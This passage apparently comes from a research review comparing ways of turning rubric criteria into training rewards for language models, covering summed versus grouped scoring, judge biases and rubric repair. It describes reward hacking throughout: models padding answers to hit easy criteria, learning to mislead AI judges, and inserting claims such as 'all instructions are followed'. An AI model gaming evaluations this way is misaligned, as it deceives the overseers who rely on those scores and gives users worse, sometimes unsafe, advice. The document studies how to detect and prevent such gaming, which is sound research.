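| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| One score for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
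| ProRubric (rewritten groups) | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

Training on the sum of the criteria raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by 28.1 points, to less than half its starting value. All-or-nothing groups recovered about a third of that loss, and whole-rubric scoring recovered nearly 40%. Both raised coverage more than the sum did. ProRubric, the researchers' own method, uses a language model to rewrite the criteria as two to five broad requirements. It did no better than asking the judge for one score from 1 to 10.

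A model twice the size showed the same pattern. Its appropriateness score fell from 62.5 before training to 29.5 with summed criteria, 45.8 with ProRubric and 47.6 with whole-rubric scoring.

One test question was just "My baby has a fever." The model trained on the sum replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the parent from seeking care. The ProRubric model's answer met both criteria and was half as long, though still very long for a reply to a worried parent.

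Training with any of the rewards in the table made the model's answers less appropriate. The only method that improved on the untrained model trained it to imitate ready-made answers, each the best of six by rubric score, rather than using rubric scores as a reward. It reached 66.3 on appropriateness, with coverage of about 35. Rubric scores were therefore useful for selecting good finished answers, even though optimizing their sum lowered appropriateness. The methods aren't directly comparable, because the imitating model learned from answers it hadn't written. The larger imitating model also lost 12 points on a difficult science test.

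Length doesn't explain why one reward did better than another. Cutting answers by 42% barely reduced the harm, and the ProRubric answers were more appropriate than the shortened ones even though they were longer. But even the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so length could still explain much of the remaining gap.

Another test supports the same conclusion. In it, a penalty for drifting from the original model kept answers short. With a strong penalty, the model trained on the sum wrote about 4,100 characters per answer and scored 49.3 on appropriateness but only 28.4 on coverage, so it had learned little. ProRubric with a milder penalty balanced the two better, scoring 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage.

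The experiment changed how the criteria were combined and also, slightly, what the judge was asked. For the sum, the judge gave a verdict on each criterion and a program added them up. For the groups, the judge gave one verdict on each group, with instructions that every criterion in it must hold. A program could have worked out the group verdicts from the separate ones, but the researchers didn't use one. AI judges often pass a compound criterion that is only half met, as Mahmoud and colleagues found, so the groups were probably less strict in practice than "all or nothing" suggests. Some of the benefit may therefore come from asking the judge a different question.

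The content of the rubric mattered too. Adding a single criterion to the sum, on whether the answer addressed the question, stayed in scope and suited the user, raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as large a gain as grouping produced. With the same addition, whole-rubric scoring reached 44.1. The gain is unsurprising because the new criterion covers almost the same things as the physicians' criteria, but it shows that better criteria and a better way of combining them can each repair part of the damage.

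### Why cheap criteria attract effort

When a rubric adds up its criteria, each criterion contributes, on average, its share of the total weight times the chance that an answer meets it. Raising that chance by 10 percentage points for a given criterion adds the same amount to the average score, whatever else the answer contains. Training therefore favors the criteria that add the most points for the least change in the model.

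The chest-pain rubric gives 5 of its 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 2 for naming other warning signs. Suppose the model recommends an ambulance in only 20% of its answers, because doing so depends on recognizing an emergency, but names warning signs in 80%, because that is easy. A round of training could raise the first rate to 23% or the second to 90%. The first change adds 0.03 × 5/10, or 0.015, to the expected score, and the second adds 0.10 × 2/10, or 0.020. The model therefore gains more by naming warning signs more often, even though the ambulance advice is worth two and a half times as many points.

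Now put the two criteria in a group that earns its 7 points only if the answer meets both. If the model meets them independently, the group adds this to the expected score:

0.7 × (chance of ambulance advice) × (chance of warning signs)

Raising the ambulance advice to 23% now adds 0.7 × 0.03 × 0.8, or about 0.017, while raising the warning signs to 90% adds 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.014, so the ambulance advice is now the better one to improve. Within a group, the most valuable criterion to improve is the one the model misses most often, because missing it also loses the points for all the others.

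Grouping changes what the model learns, but it doesn't necessarily rank finished answers correctly. In the chest-pain example, one answer said only to call an ambulance, and the other met every criterion except that one. No way of grouping the five criteria puts the first, safer answer ahead. If the ambulance criterion has a group to itself, the two answers still tie. If it shares a group with any other criterion, the safer answer fails that group and scores zero, so it can't score higher than the dangerous one.

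ProRubric deals with this by adding a failure clause to each group of criteria. The clause names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that makes an answer fail the group regardless of its other merits. If the four minor criteria formed a group with that clause, the dangerous answer would score 0 and the ambulance answer would keep its 0.5. Removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, so most of ProRubric's benefit came from other sources.

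Points still add up across groups. In one training example, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turned 32 criteria worth 233 points into four groups, with 59 points for recognizing the emergency and 118 for discussing the possible causes. An answer that gets no points for recognizing the emergency can still earn about three quarters of the total.

Before training the model, the researchers checked these incentives by editing 300 of its answers and recording how much each reward changed on a 100-point scale. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved every reward by about 1 point, so changes of that size mean little.

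| Edit to the answer | Sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item from the rubric without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Adding a name to an answer raises the reward a lot when criteria are summed, but not when they are grouped. Deleting the most important advice, however, doesn't lower any of the rewards much. With grouping, this is probably because many answers already fail the group that contains the advice, so deleting it doesn't lower the reward further. Grouping seems to help mainly by no longer rewarding padding, and much less by penalizing dangerous omissions.

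An all-or-nothing rule also gives the model less to learn from in training. The model wrote a set of answers to each prompt. When the researchers put the whole checklist into one group, all the answers within a set received the same reward about two thirds of the time, and the model learned nothing from those sets. Appropriateness was as high as with several groups, but coverage was 1.5 points lower.

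### Weaker effects in science, gains in writing

The researchers repeated the experiment in other fields with a more general measure of appropriateness, which includes whether an answer deals with the main request first and leaves out unhelpful material. The table shows how much training changed that measure and how much, before training, naming an item added to the summed score.

| Field | Change after training on the sum | Change after training with ProRubric | Reward for naming an item |
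|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 |

Medicine has both the largest reward for naming things and the largest fall. In science, naming an item earned nothing, because the criteria require real work, such as deriving a particle's threshold energy. But adding up the criteria still rewarded correct material that nobody had asked for, and the answers became less focused.

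In science, changing only how the criteria were combined helped little. Scoring the whole rubric at once and grouping criteria with their original wording each recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5 points. The science rubrics are also much shorter, averaging 7.5 criteria compared with 27 to 32 in the other fields. With only four fields to compare, the researchers couldn't tell whether the subject or the structure of the rubric made the difference.

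It's unclear whether the science answers got worse, because two AI judges disagreed when they compared answers without seeing a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always preferred the model trained on the sum, while GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of the pairs it decided. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges valued those qualities differently.

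On writing tasks, both judges overwhelmingly preferred the trained model, and the measure of appropriateness also rose. The researchers leave the reason open, but one possibility they suggest is that a writing model works new material into the text instead of tacking it on at the end. Adding up criteria therefore doesn't always make answers worse. The danger seems greatest where users need one important decision and the rubric awards many easy points for other things.

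### When longer answers earn more points

NAVER, a South Korean internet company, compared the two kinds of reward in 2026 while training its medical model KMed-31B. It trained one version with the weighted sum of separate verdicts and the other with a single score based on the whole rubric. After 200 steps, the version trained with the sum scored higher on two difficult versions of HealthBench, but this lead disappeared when NAVER adjusted the scores for length.

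| Test | Sum | Whole-rubric score | Sum, adjusted for length | Whole-rubric score, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 56.2 | 50.5 | 3.8 | 31.9 |
| HealthBench Professional | 68.3 | 64.1 | 44.6 | 53.5 |

The length adjustment leaves the score of a 2,000-character answer unchanged and subtracts a fixed amount for each character beyond that. Every extra 1,000 characters lowers the score by 7.84 points on HealthBench Hard and by 2.94 on HealthBench Professional. The gaps between the raw and adjusted scores imply that answers on HealthBench Hard averaged about 8,700 characters after training on the sum and 4,400 after training on the whole-rubric score.

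A penalty this heavy could decide the result by itself, but a much lighter one would also have reversed the order. On HealthBench Hard, the summed reward led by 5.7 points with answers about 4,300 characters longer, so whole-rubric scoring comes out ahead under any penalty above roughly 1.3 points per 1,000 characters. On HealthBench Professional, the threshold is a little under 1 point per 1,000 characters. The choice between the two rewards depends on whether the extra material is worth reading, which the raw score doesn't measure.

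NAVER suggests that a whole-rubric score stops rising once the judge considers an answer good enough, while a sum rises with each additional criterion the answer meets. For example, a judge that has already given an answer 9 out of 10 can add at most one point for a fourth list of possible causes. By the end of training, answers met 90% of the positive criteria with the sum and 73% with the whole-rubric score.

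This explanation is plausible, but whole-rubric scoring doesn't reliably keep answers short. In the ProRubric study, it produced answers of 10,700 characters, only 9% shorter than those from summed scoring, and it also had higher raw coverage. Gunjal and colleagues also found it slightly better on raw scores. The judge, its instructions and the model all differed between these studies. NAVER also trained most of its configurations only once, so chance may account for part of the gap it found.

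### What a single score hides

A judge who gives one overall score still has to decide how much each criterion counts. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) show in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* that a rubric without weights may not determine a winner. In their example, a student asks how to get to campus. One answer gives two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while the other briefly recommends a single option. Each answer meets two of the four criteria.

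If the first two criteria carry 35% of the weight each and the others 15%, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, the second answer wins by the same margin. The rubric allows either weighting, so a judge that picks a winner has added a view about which criteria matter more. Pan and colleagues call this "silent value completion" when the judge doesn't disclose it.

Their test, TradeoffBench, consists of 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks, such as comparing two numbers. A program can check each answer on five yes/no criteria, including correctness, completeness and brevity. An answer wins only if it does at least as well as the other on every criterion and better on at least one. In 1,345 of the pairs, each answer is better on at least one criterion, so the correct verdict is that neither wins under the rubric.

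Pan and colleagues first gave six open models a list showing which of two answers had done better on each criterion, so the models didn't need to read the answers. They told the models not to invent weights or go by the majority. All six were right every time one answer won outright or the two were equal. When the criteria conflicted, the models still named a winner in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the model.

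Some of these choices depended on the order of the two answers. In the 577 cases where a model chose the same answer in both orders, it always chose the one that had won more criteria, even though it had been told not to use majority rule. The judges behaved as if they were adding up equally weighted criteria, so telling a judge to weigh a rubric as a whole doesn't guarantee that it will.

These six models answered without reasoning first. Better reasoning makes a judge follow a stated rule. In a separate test of models that did reason, only 2 of 9,720 verdicts on conflicts broke the rule. GPT-6.1 Sol, a stronger model, never broke it in 400 verdicts on conflicts when it read the answers themselves. But better reasoning can't supply a rule that nobody stated. When Pan and colleagues left out the rule and said nothing about trade-offs, GPT-6.1 Sol named a winner 176 times, and in 119 of those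 verdicts it never mentioned the assumption that had decided its choice.

An unsupported winner may still be the right one. People often want a recommendation, and a good judge may weigh the criteria much as they would. TradeoffBench also tests choices between two answers, not the 1-to-10 scores that judges give in training. The problem is that the judge's weighting is hard to oversee. A developer who sees only a judge's overall scores can't tell whether it regularly prefers thorough answers to safe ones, whereas anyone can look up how many points an ambulance is worth in a formula.

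Adding up criteria also involves value judgments, since even equal weights are a choice. Pan and colleagues recommend recording that choice. Their evaluator first finds the cases where every permitted set of weights gives the same verdict. For the rest, it either withholds a verdict or records the extra assumption it used to reach one.

In most comparisons in HUMAINE, the choice of weights makes no difference to which side wins. HUMAINE is a collection in which people rated pairs of AI systems on four criteria and also chose an overall winner. Pan and colleagues looked at 30,425 of its comparisons. In 78% of them, one side was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, so it would win under any positive weights. This result contradicted the person's overall choice less than 1% of the time. If each criterion must carry between 20% and 40% of the weight, the winner is also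 the same under any allowed weights in another 2.5% of comparisons, and it contradicted the person's choice in 3.9% of those.

This fits Dawes's finding that weights often matter little, because good qualities tend to occur together. A halo effect may exaggerate the pattern, since the same person gave all the ratings. The 78% also describes outputs that nobody had optimized for these criteria. Training a model on the summed score can produce answers that are strong on the easy criteria and weak on the hard ones, and for those answers the weights do matter.

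Who scores the criteria can matter far more than how the scores are combined. In MultiPref, another collection of human ratings, Pan and colleagues applied their rule to each rater's own criterion scores, and it picked a winner that contradicted the rater's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 cases. When they applied the same rule to the average scores of three other raters, the figure rose to 28.8%. A developer who perfects the rule but uses other people's scores may still get an answer that the intended user would reject.

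### Other ways to combine verdicts

Some methods keep separate verdicts but let one criterion affect the value of another. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a language model mark which criteria depend on which. An answer shouldn't get full credit for using evidence, for instance, if its facts are wrong. Their system, GEAR, then reduces the credit for a criterion when the answer probably fails the one it depends on:

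adjusted credit = verdict × (q + (1 − q) × λ)

Here q is the probability that the answer meets the earlier criterion, and λ is the share of credit the answer keeps if it doesn't. For a strong dependency, λ is 0.2. Suppose the other four chest-pain criteria all depend on the ambulance advice. The dangerous answer fails that criterion, so its 5 points fall to 1 and its score falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The ambulance answer keeps its 0.5 and now ranks above the dangerous one, which grouping alone couldn't achieve.

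GEAR also did better than a sum in training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 72.6 on medical, writing and legal benchmarks when trained with GEAR, compared with 66.4 when trained with the sum. A strict rule that removed all dependent credit whenever an earlier criterion failed gave 64.0, worse than the sum. Lv and colleagues suggest that a strict cutoff removes deserved credit when the judge makes a mistake. For example, if the judge overlooks the ambulance advice in a good answer, the answer loses every point that depends on it.

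That result seems to conflict with the success of all-or-nothing groups in the ProRubric study, but the benchmarks that Lv and colleagues used mostly reward coverage and may not measure the loss of appropriateness that the groups reduced. People preferred GEAR's answers to the sum's in 73% of non-tied comparisons, though they were judging how well the answers fit the rubric, not whether the medical or legal advice was correct.

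Equal weights also don't always give criteria equal influence. Some judges produce a continuous score based on how much more probable "yes" is than "no". Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's gain as the difference between its average score when answers meet it and when they don't. If one criterion has a gain of 20 and another a gain of 5, the first has four times the influence, perhaps only because it is easier for the judge to check.

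Rescaling the scores so that every gain is the same mostly made the results worse. With one small judge, the share of answer sets ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because amplifying a weak signal also amplifies its errors. Limiting extreme scores instead raised the share to 77.2%. It also helped in training, where a model that started at 43.3 on WritingBench reached 45.8 with the raw scores and 52.2 with the limited ones.

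Criteria can also be weighted by the judge's confidence. In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) put each criterion to the judge in six wordings and give the criterion less weight if the answers vary. They report that this improves the judge's accuracy at picking the preferred answer. A simpler version repeats the same question and weights each criterion by how consistent the replies are, but its results were mixed. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, it raised accuracy from 62.5% to 73.1% on a test of precise instructions but lowered it from 72.9% to 71.1% on another test.

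A judge's confidence in a verdict doesn't show how important the criterion is, though. A judge can easily tell whether an answer recommends a follow-up appointment, but may be much less sure whether it makes the need for an ambulance clear enough. A rule that discounts doubtful verdicts would then give less weight to the criterion that matters most.

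## Is an overall score harder to game?

Models learn to game overall scores too. When researchers trained models on a single verdict from a judge with no rubric, the judge accepted more and more answers while the share of correct ones stayed flat or fell. In two comparisons from October 2026, overall scores did better than summed criteria, but only on tests that were themselves overall judgments.

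The studies that exposed rubric gaming can't show whether an overall score is harder to game, because they used rubric-free judges only to check the results. Mahmoud and colleagues did this, as did *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where two such judges preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% and 94% of pairs. The trained models had spent hundreds of steps learning to satisfy a rubric but had never trained against these judges, and almost any judge looks robust under those conditions.

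### The score rises while quality falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the overall score the target. A "gold" reward model stood in for human raters and labeled the data from which other reward models learned. Those reward models then supplied the scores for training. Their scores kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this curve:

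gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here d measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, α sets the early gains, and β sets how quickly they fade. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and returns to zero when d is 7.4. If β is 0.4, it peaks later and higher, at 1.79 when d is 4.5. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they allowed more useful training before the decline.

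*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The original experiment, though, used another model's score as the measure of "true" quality.

### Length, style and flattery

Wang and colleagues, who planted biases in rubric judges, describe any AI judge's score as a sum of three parts:

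score = true quality + bias + noise

A model can learn to exploit a judge's bias because the bias rewards the same feature every time, while noise varies from one answer to the next. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists biases toward long answers, fluent style, an authoritative tone and whichever answer comes first. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes biases in reward models toward agreement with the user, overconfidence and invented supporting details. It also warns that correcting one bias can lead the model to exploit another. A penalty for length, for instance, is most likely to encourage flattery or confident wording.

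A recent training run illustrates the bias toward length. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a judge's overall preferences. Its average answer grew from about 2,400 to 3,600 characters, although the judge was told to mark down padding. Training the same model on summed criteria produced answers of 9,200 characters.

Judges also often give different answers the same overall score. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges score pairs of answers in which GPT-4 had already preferred one. On a five-point scale, one of the best judges scored the preferred answer higher in 50% of pairs and gave both answers the same score in about 43%. When judges scored the same answer ten times, even the most consistent gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time. In training methods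 that magnify small differences between answers, this inconsistency can train the model toward worse answers.

### Convincing wrong answers

Mathematics allows a cleaner test, because a program can check the answers. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school math problems. The judge saw each problem and solution, but not the correct answer, and decided whether the solution's final answer was right. The table shows results on 200 other problems before training and after 150 steps.

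| Judge | Model in training | Answers the judge accepted | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 0.5 billion | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.5 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

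Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points in the 12 pairings tested. Judges that started out better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less, but even the best judge in the table accepted some plain errors. In one problem, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model set out every step correctly, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted it.

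Wang also trained both models with a reward for correct answers. This raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judge was the reason that model had not improved. The smaller model did not clearly improve with either reward, so the judge may not be the reason its accuracy failed to rise, though it could still be the reason its accuracy fell.

The same problem arises when a model grades its own answers. In Zhou (2026), *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a model trained on its own verdicts. Its pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while only about 20% of its answers were correct. Zhou had kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, about 84% of answers were correct and the pass rate exceeded accuracy by only 9 points. The pass rate can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, so a model that is usually right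 can inflate its pass rate less.

Adding judges didn't solve the problem. A panel of judges from three model families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, passed 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% after. The wrong answers that the original judge accepted were also shorter after training, so padding doesn't explain why it accepted them.

These experiments tested something narrower than a general impression of quality. The question "Is the final answer correct?" is close to a single criterion, and a rubric containing only that criterion would have the same weakness. A criterion that gave the total as 41 would probably have caught the error. Zhou found a remedy that needs no reference answer. Making the judge commit to its own solution before using the one it was grading cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1%. Much of the weakness therefore came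 from letting the judge rely on the answer it was grading. It's less clear how to apply this remedy to an essay or to medical advice, where two good answers can differ.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested overall scores on open-ended requests. Their reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9, and smaller judges learned to predict its scores. Some gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first, having learned from the reference judge's reasoning. Each smaller judge then provided the scores used to train small language models.

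Every model trained with a judge that didn't reason ended up severely reward hacking. The training judge's scores climbed toward the maximum, while the reference judge's scores eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed this.

A judge's accuracy on finished answers did little to predict how much models would game its scores. A non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters agreed with the reference judge slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (0.88 against 0.86 on a chance-corrected scale), yet it led to much worse hacking. When Liu and colleagues gave the larger judge a rubric for each request, agreement rose to 0.90, but models still learned to game its scores, so showing a judge the criteria is not enough to protect an overall score.

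One model trained on the reasoning judges' scores learned to mislead the judge instead of doing what users asked. Liu and colleagues found this by reading its outputs, and all 100 they inspected followed the same strategy. The problem had seemed solved because models trained on these scores also scored higher and higher with the reference judge, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

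The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares answers, this 8-billion-parameter model won about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. A rising score from a separate judge therefore does not prove that a model's answers have improved, which weakens the evidence from studies that use reference judges to measure rubric gaming.

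The reasoning judges may have inherited blind spots from the reference judge. When they learned to reason without copying it, the models trained against them again scored high with the training judge and low with the reference judge. gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 date from 2025, and newer judges may be harder to mislead.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would train copies of one model on the same prompts, with the same judge model, optimizer and computing budget. One copy would train on the sum of separate scores for each criterion, another on a single score for the whole rubric, and a third on a single score given without a rubric. Without all three, it would be unclear whether a difference came from the criteria or from how they were combined.

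Researchers would also need to track the whole training run, since one reward may change the model faster than another. *Rubric Dropout* grades answers throughout training with both the training judge and a stronger one. If the stronger judge is merely stricter, the gap between their scores should stay about the same, so a growing gap suggests reward hacking.

The final measure should be one that no copy was trained on, preferably blind verdicts from experts who have time to check the answers. A new AI judge is a weaker choice, as the Arena-Hard result shows. Several runs of each kind would show how much the results vary by chance.

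Ryu and colleagues come closest. They used the same medical prompts, training judge and optimizer for each reward, then had GPT-5.4 evaluate the results.

| Reward | Rubric coverage | Wins against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6% | – |
| Sum of criteria | 35.7% | 3.1% |
| Sum with two general criteria added | 37.6% | 4.3% |
| Overall preference | 27.5% | 65.4% |

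Each reward did better on the measure that resembled it. The overall-preference reward was 1 if the judge preferred the new answer to the untrained model's, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. It produced a higher win rate, which measures almost the same thing with a different judge. The summed-criteria reward produced higher rubric coverage.

The overall judge also read the rubric, and it rated each answer's coverage, correctness and freedom from padding before choosing. Its task may also have been easier, since on a sample of 40 answers, the training judge's overall preferences correlated with those of three leading models at 0.85, compared with 0.72 for its verdicts on criteria. No people judged the answers.

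*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) tested a reward that used no rubric at all for ordinary chat. The model trained on a reward model's overall scores averaged 77.1 on Arena-Hard late in training, compared with 67.4 for the model trained on summed criteria and 61.8 before training. It also fell only about 1 point from its peak, while the model trained on summed criteria fell 3.4. But the reward model and the rubric judge were different models, and the test was again an overall comparison by an AI judge.

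*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* kept the criteria and training judge fixed. Scoring the whole rubric at once did less damage than summing scores for each criterion, but the paper didn't test a rubric-free reward. Gunjal and colleagues did test one with the same judge, and it did worse than rubrics, but they measured this on HealthBench, which is itself a rubric. The evidence therefore favors a judge who weighs the criteria as a whole over a simple sum, at least in medicine, but it doesn't show that removing the rubric would help.

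### Is gaming easier to find with a rubric?

Supporters of rubrics argue that developers can find and rewrite a criterion that a model is exploiting, whereas a single score gives them little to inspect. *CARE* (2026) describes rubric rewards as harder to game than reward models, and *Open Rubric System* (2026) presents transparency as a central advantage. But *Open Rubric System* tests its rubrics on benchmarks of finished answers, which don't measure whether developers catch gaming during training.

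Xia and colleagues offer better evidence. They sorted the chat criteria into five groups, such as factual reliability and communication style, and tracked each group's score. The total kept rising while communication style stalled. When they removed the part of the communication style score that was predictable from the other groups' scores, the remainder was falling. They looked at the answers and found that the model was adding irrelevant or repetitive material to meet more criteria. Scores on criteria about conciseness had been falling steadily. An overall score could have revealed that the answers were getting worse, but not in what respect.

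This works only for faults that the rubric mentions. If no criterion penalizes false statements, every separate score can look good even as false statements become more common. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the damage showed up only on criteria that the researchers had kept out of training.

Gaming an overall score can also leave plenty of evidence. Liu and colleagues discovered the misleading outputs by reading them, much as Wang and colleagues' AI agent detected planted biases by comparing early answers with late ones. Developers can also test an overall judge by adding padding or flattery to an answer and checking whether the score rises.

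Finding the problem doesn't guarantee a fix under either method. Liu and colleagues rewrote the reference judge's instructions to target the misleading strategy, but the strategy still worked. Ryu and colleagues added criteria against padding and factual errors, but the trained model's win rate against the untrained model rose only from 3.1% to 4.3%. On HealthBench questions, the same change raised the rate from 7.1% to 18.5%, but the untrained model's answers still usually won.

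None of these studies directly compared how easily people detect the two kinds of gaming. Researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same answers, showing one group separate criterion scores and the other only a total, and see which group notices the gaming sooner. Some of the faults planted in the answers should be ones that no criterion mentions, because a detailed set of good scores might make reviewers less likely to read the answers.

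## Which changes to rubrics make them harder to game?

Developers can repair a rubric before training, change it while the model learns, or have a judge outside the training loop check the results. Most repairs and changes tested so far slow the decline in quality but don't prevent it. In the experiment that allows the clearest comparison, using an outside judge to stop training in time would have preserved more quality than changing the rubric did.

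### Telling great answers from good ones

A judge's errors near the top of the score range do the most damage, according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*. Their argument starts from a standard formula for what happens when training raises a model's reward while holding the model close to its starting point:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(score / β)

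Training changes the model more when β is smaller. Suppose β is 0.1 and the judge's scores for the model's original answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After training, 63% of the model's answers come from the tenth that the judge scored highest, and fewer than 1% come from the bottom half. Confusing a great answer with a good one therefore affects most of what the model writes, while confusing two bad answers hardly matters. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a judge who ranks only the top 10% correctly can still train a nearly ideal model.

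That calculation assumes bad answers never reach the top tenth. The formula uses the judge's scores, so the model is pushed as strongly toward a padded answer that wrongly gets full marks as toward a great one.

To help rubrics distinguish between the best answers, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each prompt, compare two answers, and turn the differences into new or revised criteria. In the longer version, GPT-4.1 repeated the comparison and revision with the two answers that scored highest under the latest rubric. In one case, two answers about a seriously ill patient tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging, which only one of them met.

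They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model, on the weighted sum of the criteria. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, or from a wider group of models in the last row. The accuracy columns show how often rubric scores matched GPT-4.1's preference between two answers, with ties counted as errors. The last two columns give the trained model's results in medicine.

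| Answers used to refine the rubric | Accuracy on strong answers | Accuracy on weak answers | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 30.0 |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 29.1 |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 31.6 |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 33.5 |
| Four great pairs, varied sources | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 35.1 |

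Refining the rubrics with four great pairs raised accuracy by 9 points on strong answers and 3 on weak ones, as the argument predicts. In longer runs, models trained on the original rubrics peaked early and then got worse. Those trained on the most refined rubrics also declined eventually, but much later.

GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also judged the comparisons behind the win rates. Zhang and colleagues chose this setup so that a mismatch between two judges' preferences couldn't affect the result, but the win rates therefore don't measure what people would prefer. The HealthBench gain is more independent evidence, although HealthBench is itself a rubric. As the imaging example shows, the method can also give the model another thing to mention, which does nothing to discourage padding.

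### Attacking a rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that looks for gaps in a rubric by trying to exploit them. A language model drafts a rubric, then tries to write an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. The attack succeeds if the grading judge gives the answer full marks and a second judge, without access to the rubric, confirms a serious fault. The system then revises the rubric, keeping the revision only if the flawed answer now loses points and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. This process continues for up to seven rounds.

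In one example, the draft rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also puts Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric checks the location too. But if the new criterion covers only the continent, an answer with another false detail would still pass.

The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for the *Chasing the Tail* method and 70.1% for the unrepaired drafts. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing out a flawed answer. The gain came from better criteria rather than more of them, since the rubrics barely grew, from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark.

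Yang and colleagues also used the rubrics to train three small models, and RubricArmor gave the best results on 13 of 15 measures. With RubricArmor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a length-adjusted win rate of 33.6% on AlpacaEval, compared with 31.9% for *Chasing the Tail* rubrics and 30.2% for the drafts. *Chasing the Tail* was slightly ahead without the length adjustment, which suggests that RubricArmor's advantage doesn't come from longer answers.

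This is only indirect evidence about gaming, because the study didn't track whether quality fell as training continued. By default, one model served as the attacker, the quality judge and the repairer, so a fault it can't detect could survive every round. An attack also has to get full marks, so the search would miss an answer like the dangerous one about chest pain, which got only half the points.

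*PReMISE* (2026) applies a similar test to existing rubrics. It combines an attacker that can read the criteria with checks on whether scores change when the criteria are reworded.

### Taking points away

Developers can also penalize a trick once they have seen it. In early training runs at Meta, models misled the judge by adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to their answers. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore added two criteria for every prompt. The answer had to be free of oddities such as long self-evaluations, and its last sentence had to be complete. An answer earned a reward only if it met every criterion, so meeting the others couldn't make up for self-praise.

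He and colleagues report that the tricks came back when they removed these criteria, but they give examples rather than rates. The share of test prompts on which the model met every criterion rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. That gain came from the whole method, which also included a judge trained on human verdicts.

General warnings may help less. Ryu and colleagues' criteria against padding and factual errors, described in the previous section, hardly improved the model's win rate. The size of a penalty also matters. In the earlier example, each statement the model added to its answer earned 0.6 points on average, and one in ten was false. For these additions to lower the score on average, the judge would have to find every false statement, and the rubric would have to deduct more than 6 points for each one instead of deducting points only for the first.

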